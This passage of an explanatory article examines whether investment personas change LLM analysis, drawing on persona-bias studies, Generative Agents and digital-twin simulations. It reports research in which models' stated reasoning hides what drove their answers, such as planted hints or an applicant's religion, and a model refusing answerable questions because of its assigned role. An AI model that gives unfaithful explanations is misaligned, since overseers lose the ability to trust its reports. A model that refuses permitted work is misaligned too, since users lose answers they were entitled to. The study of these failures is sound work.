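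The researchers then gave the models more evidence against their preferences. When all the arguments opposed the preference, the models reversed their decisions almost every time. Reversals became much less common when a few supporting arguments remained, even though most of the arguments still opposed the preference. Making the opposing arguments stronger had a limited effect. Even when those arguments predicted a 15% price move, against 5% for the supporting side, most models reversed their contrarian or momentum preference less than 60% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the weakest preference between the two styles, was the most flexible.

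A model's preference can weaken without changing its verdict. DeepSeek-V3 was confident when the evidence was balanced, but its probabilities for "buy" and "sell" moved much closer together when most of the evidence opposed its preference. A persona could have a similar effect. If it reduced the probability of "buy" from 95% to 60%, a developer who always took the most likely answer would see no difference.

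These results may not carry over to newer models. Lee and colleagues point out that a reasoning model could compare the predicted percentages and calculate the answer. Models' views can also shift. *Fin-Bias* (2026), whose test included fake opinions, found that models moved towards analysts' ratings when a report included them. A broker's rating left in the file could therefore influence every persona that reads it.

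### Expert personas and accuracy

If a role adds no knowledge, calling a model an expert should not help it much with factual questions. Researchers at the Wharton School's Generative AI Labs tested this on six models, using nearly 200 PhD-level questions from one test and 300 similarly difficult ones from another. The questions covered science, engineering and law, and each model answered every question 25 times with each prompt. Wharton's *Stop Telling AI Who to Be* reports that the expert label did not change accuracy in the vast majority of cases. Even matching the expert to the subject, such as a physics expert for physics questions, made little difference.

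Gemini 2.0 Flash was an exception and did better with expert personas. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes refused to answer when its assigned expertise didn't match the question, although it could answer without the role. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, reports that in some cases models refused more than 10 of the 25 attempts. Telling a model that it was a toddler reduced accuracy in four of the six models, while the effect of a "layperson" prompt varied. A role can therefore prevent a model from using knowledge it has. A Buffett persona could likewise make a model decline to value a chipmaker.

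Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert roles hurt performance on tasks that depend on recalling knowledge, but helped on tasks that depend more on the training that makes a model a helpful assistant.

None of this settles whether an investment style changes an analysis. An exam question specifies what the model has to find out and has one correct answer, whereas an investor has to decide what to ask. A persona may redirect a model's attention without adding any knowledge. The model may already know that captive customers are valuable and that rising unpaid bills are a warning sign, and the persona may determine which of these it examines first at Ostrey.

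Wharton summarises its finding as "Personas shape style, not substance", but says in the same summary that a compliance officer persona and a sales executive persona will flag different risks and highlight different opportunities. The choice of risks and opportunities is a large part of an investment memo's substance.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, tested open-ended work more directly. They took tasks from real conversations in which a user had assigned the model a role, and prepared versions with and without the role. Eight models attempted both versions, and a language model graded the answers against the same checklist. One task was to detect and prevent sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in patients with brain or spinal injuries. Without a role, the model described a generic prediction program. When the prompt included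 "as a data scientist", it also dealt with the shortage of sepsis cases in the data and warned that the usual fluid treatment could be dangerous after a brain injury. Its score for expert depth rose from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5.

Most of the effects were much smaller than that. The table shows how much the role changed each score, in percentage points of the scale.

| Model | Expert depth | Complete, usable procedure | Following explicit instructions |
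|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (four sizes) | +18 to +20 | +13 to +16 | −25 to −29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +11 | +4 | −29 |
| GPT-5.4 | +8 | +10 | −20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1 | +4 | −30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | −5 | −17 |

The grader was a Qwen model, which might explain why the Qwen models gained most. But graders from three other companies also found overall gains in depth and procedure on a sample of 200 pairs, and these gains remained after Ji and colleagues controlled for answer length. This is good evidence that a role can change the content of the work as well as its tone, at least in some models. However, the roles were mostly everyday and professional, and each was compared only with no role, so the experiment cannot show whether a value investor and a growth investor would read the same filing differently.

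Persona packs rely on detailed instructions, so the loss in following instructions matters for them. A simple program checked requirements such as word counts, forbidden words and fixed closing phrases, so the result does not depend on a grader's taste. In most of the models, answers with a role also contained somewhat more unsupported detail, largely because they elaborated more. Ji and colleagues examined 321 such failures by the largest Qwen model and found that about a third were unsupported statistics. An investment persona that sounds more expert may therefore produce more figures that need checking.

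Personas can make a large difference on tasks that call for judgement. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) had one model judge the same material under 1,500 personas and compared its labels with human ones. The personas' F1 scores ranged from 0.416 to 0.792. The best and worst of 1,500 personas will differ partly by luck, but this gap is far larger than expert personas usually produce on exam questions. Valuing a company involves both factual tasks, such as checking a debt figure, and judgements, such as whether a competitive advantage will last.

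### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

The role affects the explanation as well as the decision. A Buffett persona will probably cite the company's moat to justify a purchase, even if the model chose "buy" because its training had biased it toward the company. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a plausible reason shows only that the model can generate reasons, not that it has identified what caused its decision.

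*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, or worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. These features influenced the models' answers, but the models' step-by-step explanations did not mention them.

The written "thinking" of reasoning models can also leave out what changed their answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic planted hints in questions for two such models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. When a hint changed the answer, Claude's explanation mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the length of a 389-line investment memo is not evidence that it gives the real reasons for its conclusion.

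More recent results vary widely. Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 open-weight models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their final answers. Different ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Still, a memo is a final answer, so its reader may miss an influence that the thinking would reveal. The newest commercial models show only a summary of their thinking, which makes the thinking harder to check.

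Models' stated reasoning can also omit factors that affected a financial decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a loan-approval test on Claude Sonnet 4 in which researchers added one sentence about the applicant's religion and left the financial details unchanged. When this reversed the decision, the model's reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, cites a study of financial classification in which the models' explanations of which inputs mattered did not match the inputs that had driven their answers.

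Written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful then, but also that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. If a persona has to calculate Ostrey's owner earnings before it can compare them with the price, the calculation probably affects the verdict. A paragraph about honest managers, written after the verdict, is much weaker evidence of what led to it.

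Asking a model to explain its decision can also change the decision. In experiments with risky choices, *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most conversational models' choices closer to those of a perfectly rational economic agent. Asking for a full mathematical explanation often led to less rational choices than asking for the short one. A baseline that returns only "buy" or "sell" is therefore a poor comparison for a persona that has to write a memo.

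Changing the evidence is a more direct way to check a stated reason. If the value persona recommends buying Ostrey because customers can't get their parts elsewhere, the developer can edit the file to say that three rivals sell the same parts, then run the persona several more times. If the persona recommends buying just as often but gives a different reason, the original reason probably had little effect on the recommendation.

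## What Generative Agents showed about believable behaviour

An investment agent that follows a company for months has to stay in character as its notes pile up. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) addressed the same problem in Smallville, a simulated town with 25 characters. They gave each character a memory so that people would find its behaviour believable over several days. Later studies compared simulated people with the real people they were meant to represent.

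### A town of 25 characters

Each character began as a one-paragraph description. John Lin's describes a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people, lives with his wife Mei and their son Eddy, and thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is kind. The program split the paragraph at its semicolons and stored each phrase as a memory. All 25 characters ran on one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and nobody scripted their conversations. Park and colleagues say the characters plan and remember, but they call this shorthand and don't mean that the program has human-like agency.

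Everything a character perceives goes into its memory stream, a list of sentences that also records when the program created each memory and last used it. The list soon becomes too long for the model to read at every step, so the program scores each memory and passes on only the best ones:

*score = recency + importance + relevance*

- Recency falls by 0.5% for every game hour since the program last retrieved the memory. After a day without use, it is down to 89% of its starting value.
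- Importance is the model's own rating of the event from 1 to 10. Cleaning a room got a 2, and asking a crush out on a date got an 8.
- Relevance compares the meaning of the memory with the current situation, using embeddings. A conversation about a chemistry test should bring up memories of the teacher, not of breakfast.

The program rescales each part of the score to run from 0 to 1, then adds the parts. The character's description influences this score less than one might expect, because the prompt that Park and colleagues print for rating importance contains the memory but nothing about the character. Two characters who witness the same event should therefore get about the same importance rating for it.

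### One character's cycle

Klaus Mueller is a simulated 20-year-old sociology student. When he reads a book on gentrification or talks to a librarian about his research, the program adds the event to his memory stream. The program starts a reflection when the importance ratings of recent events total more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. It gives the model Klaus's 100 latest memories and asks for three general questions that those memories could answer, such as what he is passionate about. It then retrieves memories relevant to each question, and the model writes conclusions and cites the memories that support them. One conclusion is that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification. The program adds this to the memory stream too, so later reflections can build on it.

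Reflection can change an answer as well as its wording. Park and colleagues asked an agent named Klaus which acquaintance he would choose to spend an hour with. Without reflections, he chose Wolfgang, a dorm neighbour he often passed but hardly knew. With reflections, he chose Maria Lopez, who was also absorbed in research.

The program also plans each character's day. The model receives a summary of the character and of the previous day, and drafts a plan for the new day in five to eight blocks. It then divides these into hours, and the hours into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. In one entry, Klaus sits at his desk for three hours from 9 am and takes notes for his paper. When Park and colleagues left out the plan and asked the model only what Klaus would do next, he ate lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at 1 pm.

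At each time step, the program adds what Klaus perceives to his memories and prompts the model to decide whether he should react or carry on with his plan. On the night of 13 February, Maria invites him to a Valentine's Day party at the café. He accepts and is there at five the next afternoon. The program adds what happens at the party to his memories.

### How people ranked the answers

After two simulated days, Park and colleagues interviewed the characters. They wrote five questions in each of five areas:

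| Area | Example |
|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | What is your typical weekday like? |
| Memory | Who is running for mayor? |
| Plans | What will you be doing at 10 am tomorrow? |
| Reactions | Your breakfast is burning. What would you do? |
| Reflections | Which person you met recently would you like to spend time with, and why? |

Generative Agents recruited 100 raters online. Each rater watched a replay of one character's life and could read everything in that character's memory. For one question from each area, the rater then ranked five answers from most to least believable. One answer came from the full program and three came from versions with some parts removed. A crowdworker (someone hired online for small tasks) wrote the fifth in the character's voice after watching the same replay.

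Park and colleagues converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system similar to chess ratings.

| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full program | 29.89 |
| Without reflections | 26.88 |
| Without reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworker | 22.95 |
| Without observations, reflections or plans | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the most limited version. With TrueSkill's usual settings, the ratings imply that a rater would prefer the full program to the most limited version about nine times in ten, and to the version without reflections about seven times in ten. Park and colleagues also report a difference of eight standard deviations between the top and bottom versions, but they divided by the uncertainty of the ratings, which shrinks as more people take part. Their figure therefore isn't comparable with an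 ordinary effect size.

The experiment may understate the value of the parts removed from the limited versions. All the versions answered questions at the end of a simulation run by the full program, so the limited versions could draw on the parts they were allowed to see of a history it had produced. The comparison with human crowdworkers is weaker evidence. Park and colleagues meant it as a check for basic competence, and they had to replace four crowdworkers' answers that were incoherent or out of character. Beating the crowdworkers doesn't show that the program writes a character better than a novelist would.

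### News, a party and some errors

Park and colleagues also measured how news and acquaintance spread through the town. At the start, only Sam Moore knew that he was running for mayor, and only Isabella Rodriguez knew about the party she was planning. Two days later, 8 of the 25 characters knew about Sam's candidacy and 13 knew about the party. The researchers traced each character's knowledge to a specific conversation in its memory. The share of pairs who knew of each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 to about 222 of the 300 possible pairs. Of the characters' 453 answers about whether they knew one another, six were made up.

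Five of the twelve characters who had heard about the party attended. Three others said they had other commitments. The remaining four told the researchers they were interested but had never put the party into their plans, so what a character said in an interview did not always match what it did.

Some errors came from memory. Rajiv Patel said he hadn't followed the election closely, although he had heard about Sam's candidacy. Tom Moreno remembered that he was going to discuss the election at the party but was not sure there was a party. Characters also added details. Isabella said Sam would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her, and Yuriko Yamamoto credited her neighbour Adam Smith with writing *The Wealth of Nations*. Other characters walked into shops after closing time or into an occupied one-person bathroom.

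Errors in which agents act out of character matter more for investment personas. Mei Lin greeted her husband formally and told him that it had been good talking to him. Isabella rarely turned down other agents' suggestions for her party, even ones that didn't fit her interests, such as a Shakespeare reading or a networking event. Over time the suggestions changed her interests, and when asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was "very interested" in it. Park and colleagues suspect that the training that makes models polite and cooperative caused these errors. A short-seller agent that reads optimistic memos from its colleagues could drift towards their view in the same way.

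### What a believability score leaves out

The raters judged whether an answer seemed believable for a character with a particular history. A convincing voice was not enough, since a rater could check the memory stream and see that Rajiv had heard about the election. But an answer can be believable without being distinctive. Klaus said he would quickly turn off the stove if his breakfast were burning, which almost anyone would do.

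Park and colleagues did not give two characters the same evidence and compare their judgements. The closest the study comes is gossip about a candidate named Sam. In one conversation Tom said that he disliked Sam and found him out of touch, while John told a user that he liked Sam's platform. At least part of this disagreement was in the input, because John's starting paragraph already called Sam "a kind and nice man".

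The ranking also can't show how much the characters' starting descriptions contributed, because no version of the program kept a character's memories and removed its description, or gave Klaus's memories to a character with Maria's description. After two days, the characters differed in where they had been and whom they had met as well as in their personalities, so two characters with identical descriptions might still have given quite different interviews.

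Believability still became a common standard. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) cites a review by Larooij and colleagues, in which 22 of 35 studies of language-model simulations used it as their main test. According to the 2026 paper, believability may be enough for brainstorming or for showing that a simulation can produce some behaviour, but not for predicting what would happen in new circumstances, because that depends on whether the simulation produces the behaviour for plausible reasons. This limit matters for investment agents because they face new circumstances with every company report.

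*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) warns that fluent, assertive or authoritative language can also lead human judges to overestimate the quality of an analysis. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) similarly criticises tests that treat fluency and a consistent style as signs of human realism. A persona file that includes instructions to write in a famous investor's confident voice encourages these same qualities.

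### Simulations of 1,052 real people

Comparing an agent's answers with a real person's is a stricter test. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 American adults for this comparison. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their life story and their views on society. The participants also answered the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), took a personality test, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated the survey, test and games, which showed how consistent people's own responses are.

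The researchers then asked a model to answer as each participant, varying the information it received. One version received five demographic facts, and another received a short paragraph the participant had written about themselves. Others received the interview, the participant's other survey answers, or both. The researchers always withheld the participant's answer to the question the model was predicting, and they removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview.

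The first analysis used GPT-4o. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025) reports its widely quoted result, that the interview-based agents matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers. The revised paper of November 2026 uses Claude Opus 5.5, and the table gives its results. The third column divides each survey score by the participants' own consistency, 79.5%; the 85% figure was calculated the same way.

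| Information given to the model | Survey answers matched | Relative to people's own consistency | Correlation with personality scores | Average error in money games (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the sample's typical answer | 59.3% | 75% | – | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Short self-written persona | 59.7% | 75% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
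| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

Giving everyone the most common answer, with no model and no knowledge of the individual, reaches 75% on this scale (first row), which makes a figure such as 85% less impressive. The short persona does no better on the survey. The interview adds about ten percentage points of raw accuracy, a large improvement given that people themselves reach only 79.5%.

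For 200 participants, Park and colleagues also ran the model with no information about the person, as a neutral baseline. Simulations based on demographics agreed with this baseline 75% of the time and with the real person only 61% of the time. Simulations based on the interview and survey answers agreed with the baseline 64% of the time and with the real person 73% of the time. Demographics alone therefore left the model close to its default, while detailed information moved it towards the individual.

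The improvement depended little on how the participants spoke. When a model reduced the interviews to bullet points, which kept the facts and removed the wording, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. With a random 80% of each interview deleted, accuracy was still 67.1%. The interviews directly answered about one survey question in ten and gave grounds for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For example, a model can work out that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

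Richer information didn't help in the money games. None of the simulations clearly beat predicting the average choice for everyone, and those given the interview and survey answers correlated less with individual choices than those given demographics alone. The simulated players stayed closer than real people to the choices that maximise earnings. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal how people see themselves but not how they behave when incentives are involved.

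Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, which develops simulations of people, and a fourth owns shares in it. The design and first analysis predate the company. The finding about money games, at least, would not help such a company promote its product.

### Later tests with weaker results

Rich personal data helps much less when the new questions differ greatly from the old ones. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built simulations of people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies. The studies measured 164 outcomes on topics including luxury goods, privacy and hiring algorithms. Accuracy measures how close a prediction is to the person's answer, so predicting 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. Correlation measures how well the simulations predict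 which people score higher than others.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with real people |
|---|---|---|
| No model: random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The hundreds of extra answers made no significant difference to accuracy compared with demographics. They did improve the correlation, but 0.197 is still low.

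The two studies used different measures, so their accuracy figures can't be compared directly. Their conclusions probably differ because the General Social Survey includes many related questions about religion, politics and family, and a two-hour life story bears on most of them. A personality test gives little information about whether someone will want a particular luxury product. Park and colleagues similarly warn that an interview about fashion would be a poor basis for simulating someone's exercise habits.

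Short personas can make little difference even when they produce very consistent answers. In *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation*, da Silva, Minetto and colleagues (2026) combined two genders, two income levels, two political leanings and three personality types into 24 personas. They ran 50 copies of each, 1,200 agents in total, and had every agent rate the mood of 50 city photographs on a five-point scale from negative to positive. On average, 87% of the copies of a persona gave a photograph the same rating.

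The differences between personas were small. On a scale from −2 to +2, low-income personas gave an average rating of −0.32 and high-income ones −0.04. Conservative and progressive personas differed by 0.10, and gender made no measurable difference. Persona accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings, but this figure understates its effect because much of the variation came from the photographs. The averages don't show whether low-income personas rated every scene slightly lower or reacted to particular scenes.

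The same model agreed with human raters at least as well without a persona as with one. On the five-point task, its F1 score was 0.433 without a persona and 0.309 with one. It gave one of the two extreme ratings 78% of the time with a persona and about 65% without one, compared with 35% for people.

da Silva and colleagues used one small model, Qwen3-VL 8B, and their personas were bare labels. Nothing in "high income, conservative, analytical" tells a model how to judge a street, whereas an investment persona pack does contain instructions for judging a company. The high agreement between copies also owes a lot to the settings, which removed nearly all the randomness. The results are more relevant to one-sentence investor roles than to persona packs.

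Two other studies suggest that prompting has limits. *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (2025) compared agents with the real X users they imitated, in English and German, and concluded that realistic behaviour required fine-tuning. In the 1,052-person study, too, an open model fine-tuned on other participants' data did best, matching 75.2% of survey answers. It matched only 62.2% when fine-tuned on demographics alone, so the training also needed rich information.

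### What carries over to investment personas

Memory should help an investment agent stay consistent with its earlier work. The short-seller persona that analysed Ostrey Pumps, the invented company, said it would close its position if customers paid their bills within two quarters. An agent without a memory can't apply that condition six months later. But Smallville's formula could easily fail to retrieve it, since a memory the agent hasn't retrieved for a month keeps less than 3% of its recency score. The condition's ranking against fresh news would then depend almost entirely on importance and relevance. A developer could avoid this by loading the original thesis every time, though the agent still might not trade consistently.

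*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* tested 25 open models on personality questionnaires, with more than two million responses, and found that including the conversation history could make the answers more variable. Detailed persona instructions had mixed effects. The Smallville raters favoured answers that fitted a character's past, which a character can give even if its attitudes change, as Isabella's did.

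The interview results are encouraging for persona distillation because they suggest that the content of an investor's letters matters more than their style. However, the model's training data did not cover the participants, so the poor results for short personas are a better guide to how such personas would perform for a little-known fund manager than for Buffett.

An investor's own account may still be a poor guide to what they buy. In the 1,052-person study, richer self-descriptions did not help in the money games, the only part where participants made choices with money at stake. The games involved small sums and no companies, so they are only indirect evidence about investing. Park and colleagues propose adding records of what people do, as the Fund2Persona study did with fund managers' trades.

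Believability is much easier to achieve than any of this. If raters who know Buffett's letters were asked whether the folksy or the formal memo on Ostrey was more believable as his work, they would probably pick the folksy one, although the two differ only in wording.

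## Whether personas ask different questions and look up different evidence

The questions an agent asks and the documents it opens are a better guide than its writing style to whether it has a different view, because it can write a believable folksy memo without doing anything new. A developer can dictate the questions in a checklist, or the agent can form them itself from little more than a label such as "short seller". The agent may also ask follow-up questions based on what it finds.

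All three could happen at Ostrey Pumps, the invented company whose customers' unpaid bills rose from $60 million to $95 million. If a short-seller pack contains the line "check whether profit arrives as cash", any model that follows instructions will check. A model told only "you are a short seller" might check without being told to. Suppose a note in the accounts then shows that one distributor owes $30 million of the total. A short seller would ask whether the distributor has resold the pumps or is just storing them, and a value investor might ask whether the distributor could switch to another supplier. The persona affects what each looks up next, even though both have read the same note.

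Many investment systems dictate the questions their agents ask. The little evidence on questions that personas form themselves comes mostly from outside finance. Researchers have also tested follow-up questions, but not whether an investment style changes them.

### The two NVIDIA memos

FundaPod's paired memos on NVIDIA show how a checklist can change an analysis. Zhu and colleagues gave both runs the same stored evidence and changed only the final writing stage. The short neutral memo gave roughly equal weight to each part of a standard template. The Buffett memo, about ten times as long, added the pack's eight-question filter, a review of the managers, and signs that NVIDIA's competitive advantage was widening or narrowing. The Buffett agent also calculated return on invested capital (profit relative to the money put into the business) and cash conversion (how much of the profit arrives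 as cash). The neutral agent had the data for both calculations but didn't make them.

The Buffett memo included a passage on his circle of competence, which placed NVIDIA at the boundary, "leaning outside". The neutral memo had no similar passage. The model could describe the business but could not forecast whether developers would stay with CUDA, NVIDIA's software, through several generations of chips. It continued the analysis because the company's finances were so strong, but concluded "Don't Buy".

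The neutral memo also listed a weakening of CUDA's hold on developers among the facts that would change its conclusion, but its central question was whether the big cloud companies would keep spending at the current rate through 2026 and 2027. The Buffett memo needed a ten-year earnings estimate, so the same risk became a reason not to trust any valuation. Both memos raised the CUDA risk, but the persona seems to have changed how much it mattered.

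The pair isn't enough to establish whether personas ask different questions. It covers one company and one run of each version, so a second neutral run might have raised some of the same points as the persona run. The templates and lengths also differed, and Zhu and colleagues printed the most distinctive excerpts. They describe the pair as a small precursor to their planned blind ratings, which will cover several companies.

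A third memo would help, written by a neutral analyst who receives the Buffett template and its eight questions with Buffett's name removed. If it matched the Buffett memo, the difference between the first two memos would come from the checklist, and the identity would add nothing. The comparison still wouldn't show whether personas search for different evidence, because every agent would have the same stored evidence.

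### Searches that the developer dictates

A developer can also specify what each persona looks for. *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (2026) describes a simulated stock market in which each type of investor has its own prompt for reading the same public information. The value prompt covers price levels, asset quality and whether earnings will last. The momentum prompt covers trend strength, trading volume and whether news is still spreading or has already attracted many investors. *FINSKILLOPS* (2026) applies a similar idea to questions about company filings, using five analyst agents with prompts that set the range of material each should retrieve.

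In one part of Asaad and colleagues' experiment, the program itself searched each filing with a query that reflected the persona. FundaPod's personas can also end research early. A value persona may run its filter first, and if the company fails it, the system writes a brief assessment and stops.

These designs can give agents different evidence, which is useful for dividing up work, but they don't show whether a model would search differently if told only that it was a value investor.

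*Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (Brennan and Cheong, 2026) describes a research assistant for an archive of about 6,900 documents, with six personas on the same underlying system. Each persona rewrites the user's question, retrieves documents with the new query and interprets the results. An early version used named characters, including a Socratic questioner. Brennan and Cheong decided to dictate the search after realising that the Socratic questioner and a legal scholar would probably rewrite a question in almost the same way, since both would look for precedents and for the strongest argument on each side.

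Brennan and Cheong replaced the characters with six roles, such as a technologist, an ethicist and a "network mapper" who traces collaborations. Each role has instructions for where to start in the archive, how to write queries, how to rank the results and what to give low priority. The network mapper gives low priority to single-author work, even when it is central to the topic, and the technologist does the same for theory that never mentions an actual system. They keep these instructions separate from the description of each persona's voice, so they can change one without the other.

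Brennan and Cheong revise the search instructions when several personas' queries for the same question are nearly identical. This check makes different queries likely, but differently worded queries can still return the same pages, so the retrieved documents are a better test than the queries. They planned to compare the documents each persona retrieves but report no figures for the overlap.

Because the archive uses keyword search, they predict that a role that looks for technical vocabulary will be easy to distinguish from the others. They expect a role that depends on how a document relates to the rest of the archive, such as a librarian concerned with its origin, to be harder to distinguish. This matters for investment personas because a short seller looks for what the accounts leave out, and a keyword search can't find a missing disclosure. The agent needs a tool that compares this year's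 filing with last year's. Without one, the short seller may end up reading the same passages as the other personas.

Instructions also have no effect if the agent never receives them. When Brennan and Cheong moved their system to new development software, three unplanned personas, apparently written by an AI assistant in that software, replaced three of the original six. In *mimeo* (Kassis, 2026), a coding agent could choose to open a file about a named expert, but it did so in only 5 of 16 runs.

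### Questions that agents form themselves

An early study recorded how personas searched when nobody told them what to look up. Borman, Pizzato and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Personas Dream of Bull Markets?*, gave GPT-4 a level of low, medium or high on each of five personality traits, which made 243 personas. The traits were openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each persona had $1,000 to invest in one of five invented companies:

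| Company | Return if it succeeds | Chance of losing the investment |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 5% | 10% |
| Platinum | 35% | 30% |
| Emerald | 89% | 50% |
| Ruby, "eco-conscious" | 25% | 30% |
| Sapphire, new technology | 80% | 60% |

The first three have the same expected value, $945 for every $1,000 invested, and the other two are worse. Before investing, a persona could look into each company up to five times, by doing its own research or talking to an expert. The program recorded every choice of company and method. Borman and colleagues then checked whether each trait affected the search in the direction that studies of people suggest.

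| What the program recorded | Traits that fitted the human research | Traits that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Own research or an expert | All five | None |
| Amount of research before investing | Openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness | Neuroticism |
| Research into the eco-conscious company | Openness, agreeableness | Extraversion |

The personas matched 11 of these 13 expectations. For example, conscientious personas preferred their own research and extraverted ones preferred the expert. The personas failed most clearly on neuroticism. Neurotic people tend to take longer over such decisions, but most of the highly neurotic personas did fewer than five of the 25 possible pieces of research.

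The personas' searches matched research on people more closely than their descriptions of themselves did. In a separate survey, Borman and colleagues asked the personas whether they would rather research a topic alone or ask for help. Only three of the five traits matched the research on people in the survey, compared with all five in the simulation. Developers can therefore learn more about how a persona searches by recording its searches than by asking it.

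This is good evidence that a short description can change an agent's search, but the search was very artificial. Researching a company returned no information and only updated a count of how many times the persona had researched it, so no finding could prompt a follow-up question. The prompt also included an instruction to consider each aspect of the personality when choosing what to research. And the personas had personality traits, not investment styles, so a conscientious investor might research for longer than others but still ask the usual questions.

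Some market simulations give agents an investment style. In *TwinMarket* (2025), agents query news and announcements, then choose which industry indexes to focus on that day. They choose from the indexes they hold and a list the system recommends, so the persona can affect only part of the search. The prompt tells them to consider their persona and investment style, and it suggests the style as a reason they might give, so their stated reasons are weak evidence of how they chose.

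In *Macro Control and Capability Evaluation of Black-Box World Models*, Niu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a market on the same simulator and let agents choose which indicators to query. Technical agents, which trade on price patterns, query prices and money flows, while fundamental agents query valuation ratios. The two types do look up different evidence, but this difference is close to what their labels mean. Comparing the queries of two kinds of fundamental investor, such as value and growth, would be more informative. Niu and colleagues deliberately judge the market only by its inputs and outputs, so they do not measure how much the agents' searches differ.

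Other studies suggest that the model keeps asking many of the same questions whatever its persona. Brennan and Cheong also compared a skeptical character with an earnest one on the same model. When a user complained that a coworker kept taking credit for their work, both characters recommended a calm, direct conversation and suggested almost the same words for it. The skeptic also considered whether the coworker was careless or malicious, and advised collecting evidence before going to a manager. Brennan and Cheong conclude that the model supplies the core of the advice and the persona affects what surrounds it. They ran each prompt only once per character, so some of the additions could be due to chance.

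The additions could still be the valuable part for an investor. If every persona asks about Ostrey's sales growth and only one asks who owes the $95 million, that one question could decide the case.

Kassis tested whether an expert persona changes which problems an agent notices. He gave Claude Sonnet 5 engineering tasks with planted problems, under four conditions: no persona, a one-line persona, a profile written from the model's memory, and a longer profile compiled from an expert's public work. The agent found 94% to 97% of the planted problems in every condition. Since it found nearly all of them without a persona, adding one could hardly improve the result. The test also counted only the planted problems, so it would miss anything else that a persona led the agent to notice.

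The material that an agent reads may also weaken its persona. Kassis asked four language models to guess which of four experts an answer imitated. When he added about 7,000 characters of evidence to short requests for advice, the share of correct guesses fell by 18 to 23 percentage points. The models could have been responding to voice or content, so this doesn't show that the agent's questions became more alike. But company filings are much longer than 7,000 characters, so a test on short prompts is a poor guide to how a persona behaves in full research.

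### Perspectives and follow-up questions in research agents

The most direct measurement comes from STORM, a system that writes encyclopedia articles, described in *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (2024). Shao, Jiang and colleagues built it because models tended to produce basic questions when asked for questions about a topic. In STORM, a model uses the tables of contents of Wikipedia articles on related topics to identify five perspectives for researching the new topic, and the program adds a sixth that covers basic facts. For the opening ceremony of the 2022 Winter Olympics, an event planner might ask about transport and the budget, while a layperson would ask what happened.

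For each perspective, the model plays a writer who interviews a simulated expert for up to five rounds. The model turns every question into web searches, the program removes unreliable pages, and the model answers from the rest. The writer sees each answer before asking the next question, so it can ask follow-ups.

Shao and colleagues then removed one part at a time and kept the total number of questions equal. In one version, the question prompt contained no perspective. In another, the model wrote all its questions at once, without seeing any answers. The table gives the average number of different sources each version found. It also compares GPT-4's outlines with those of human-written articles by how similar their headings were and what share of the names in the human headings GPT-4's outlines included.

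| Version | Different sources | Similarity of headings | Names included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 99.83 | 92.73% | 45.91% |
| No perspectives | 54.36 | 92.39% | 42.70% |
| No follow-up questions | 39.56 | 88.75% | 39.30% |

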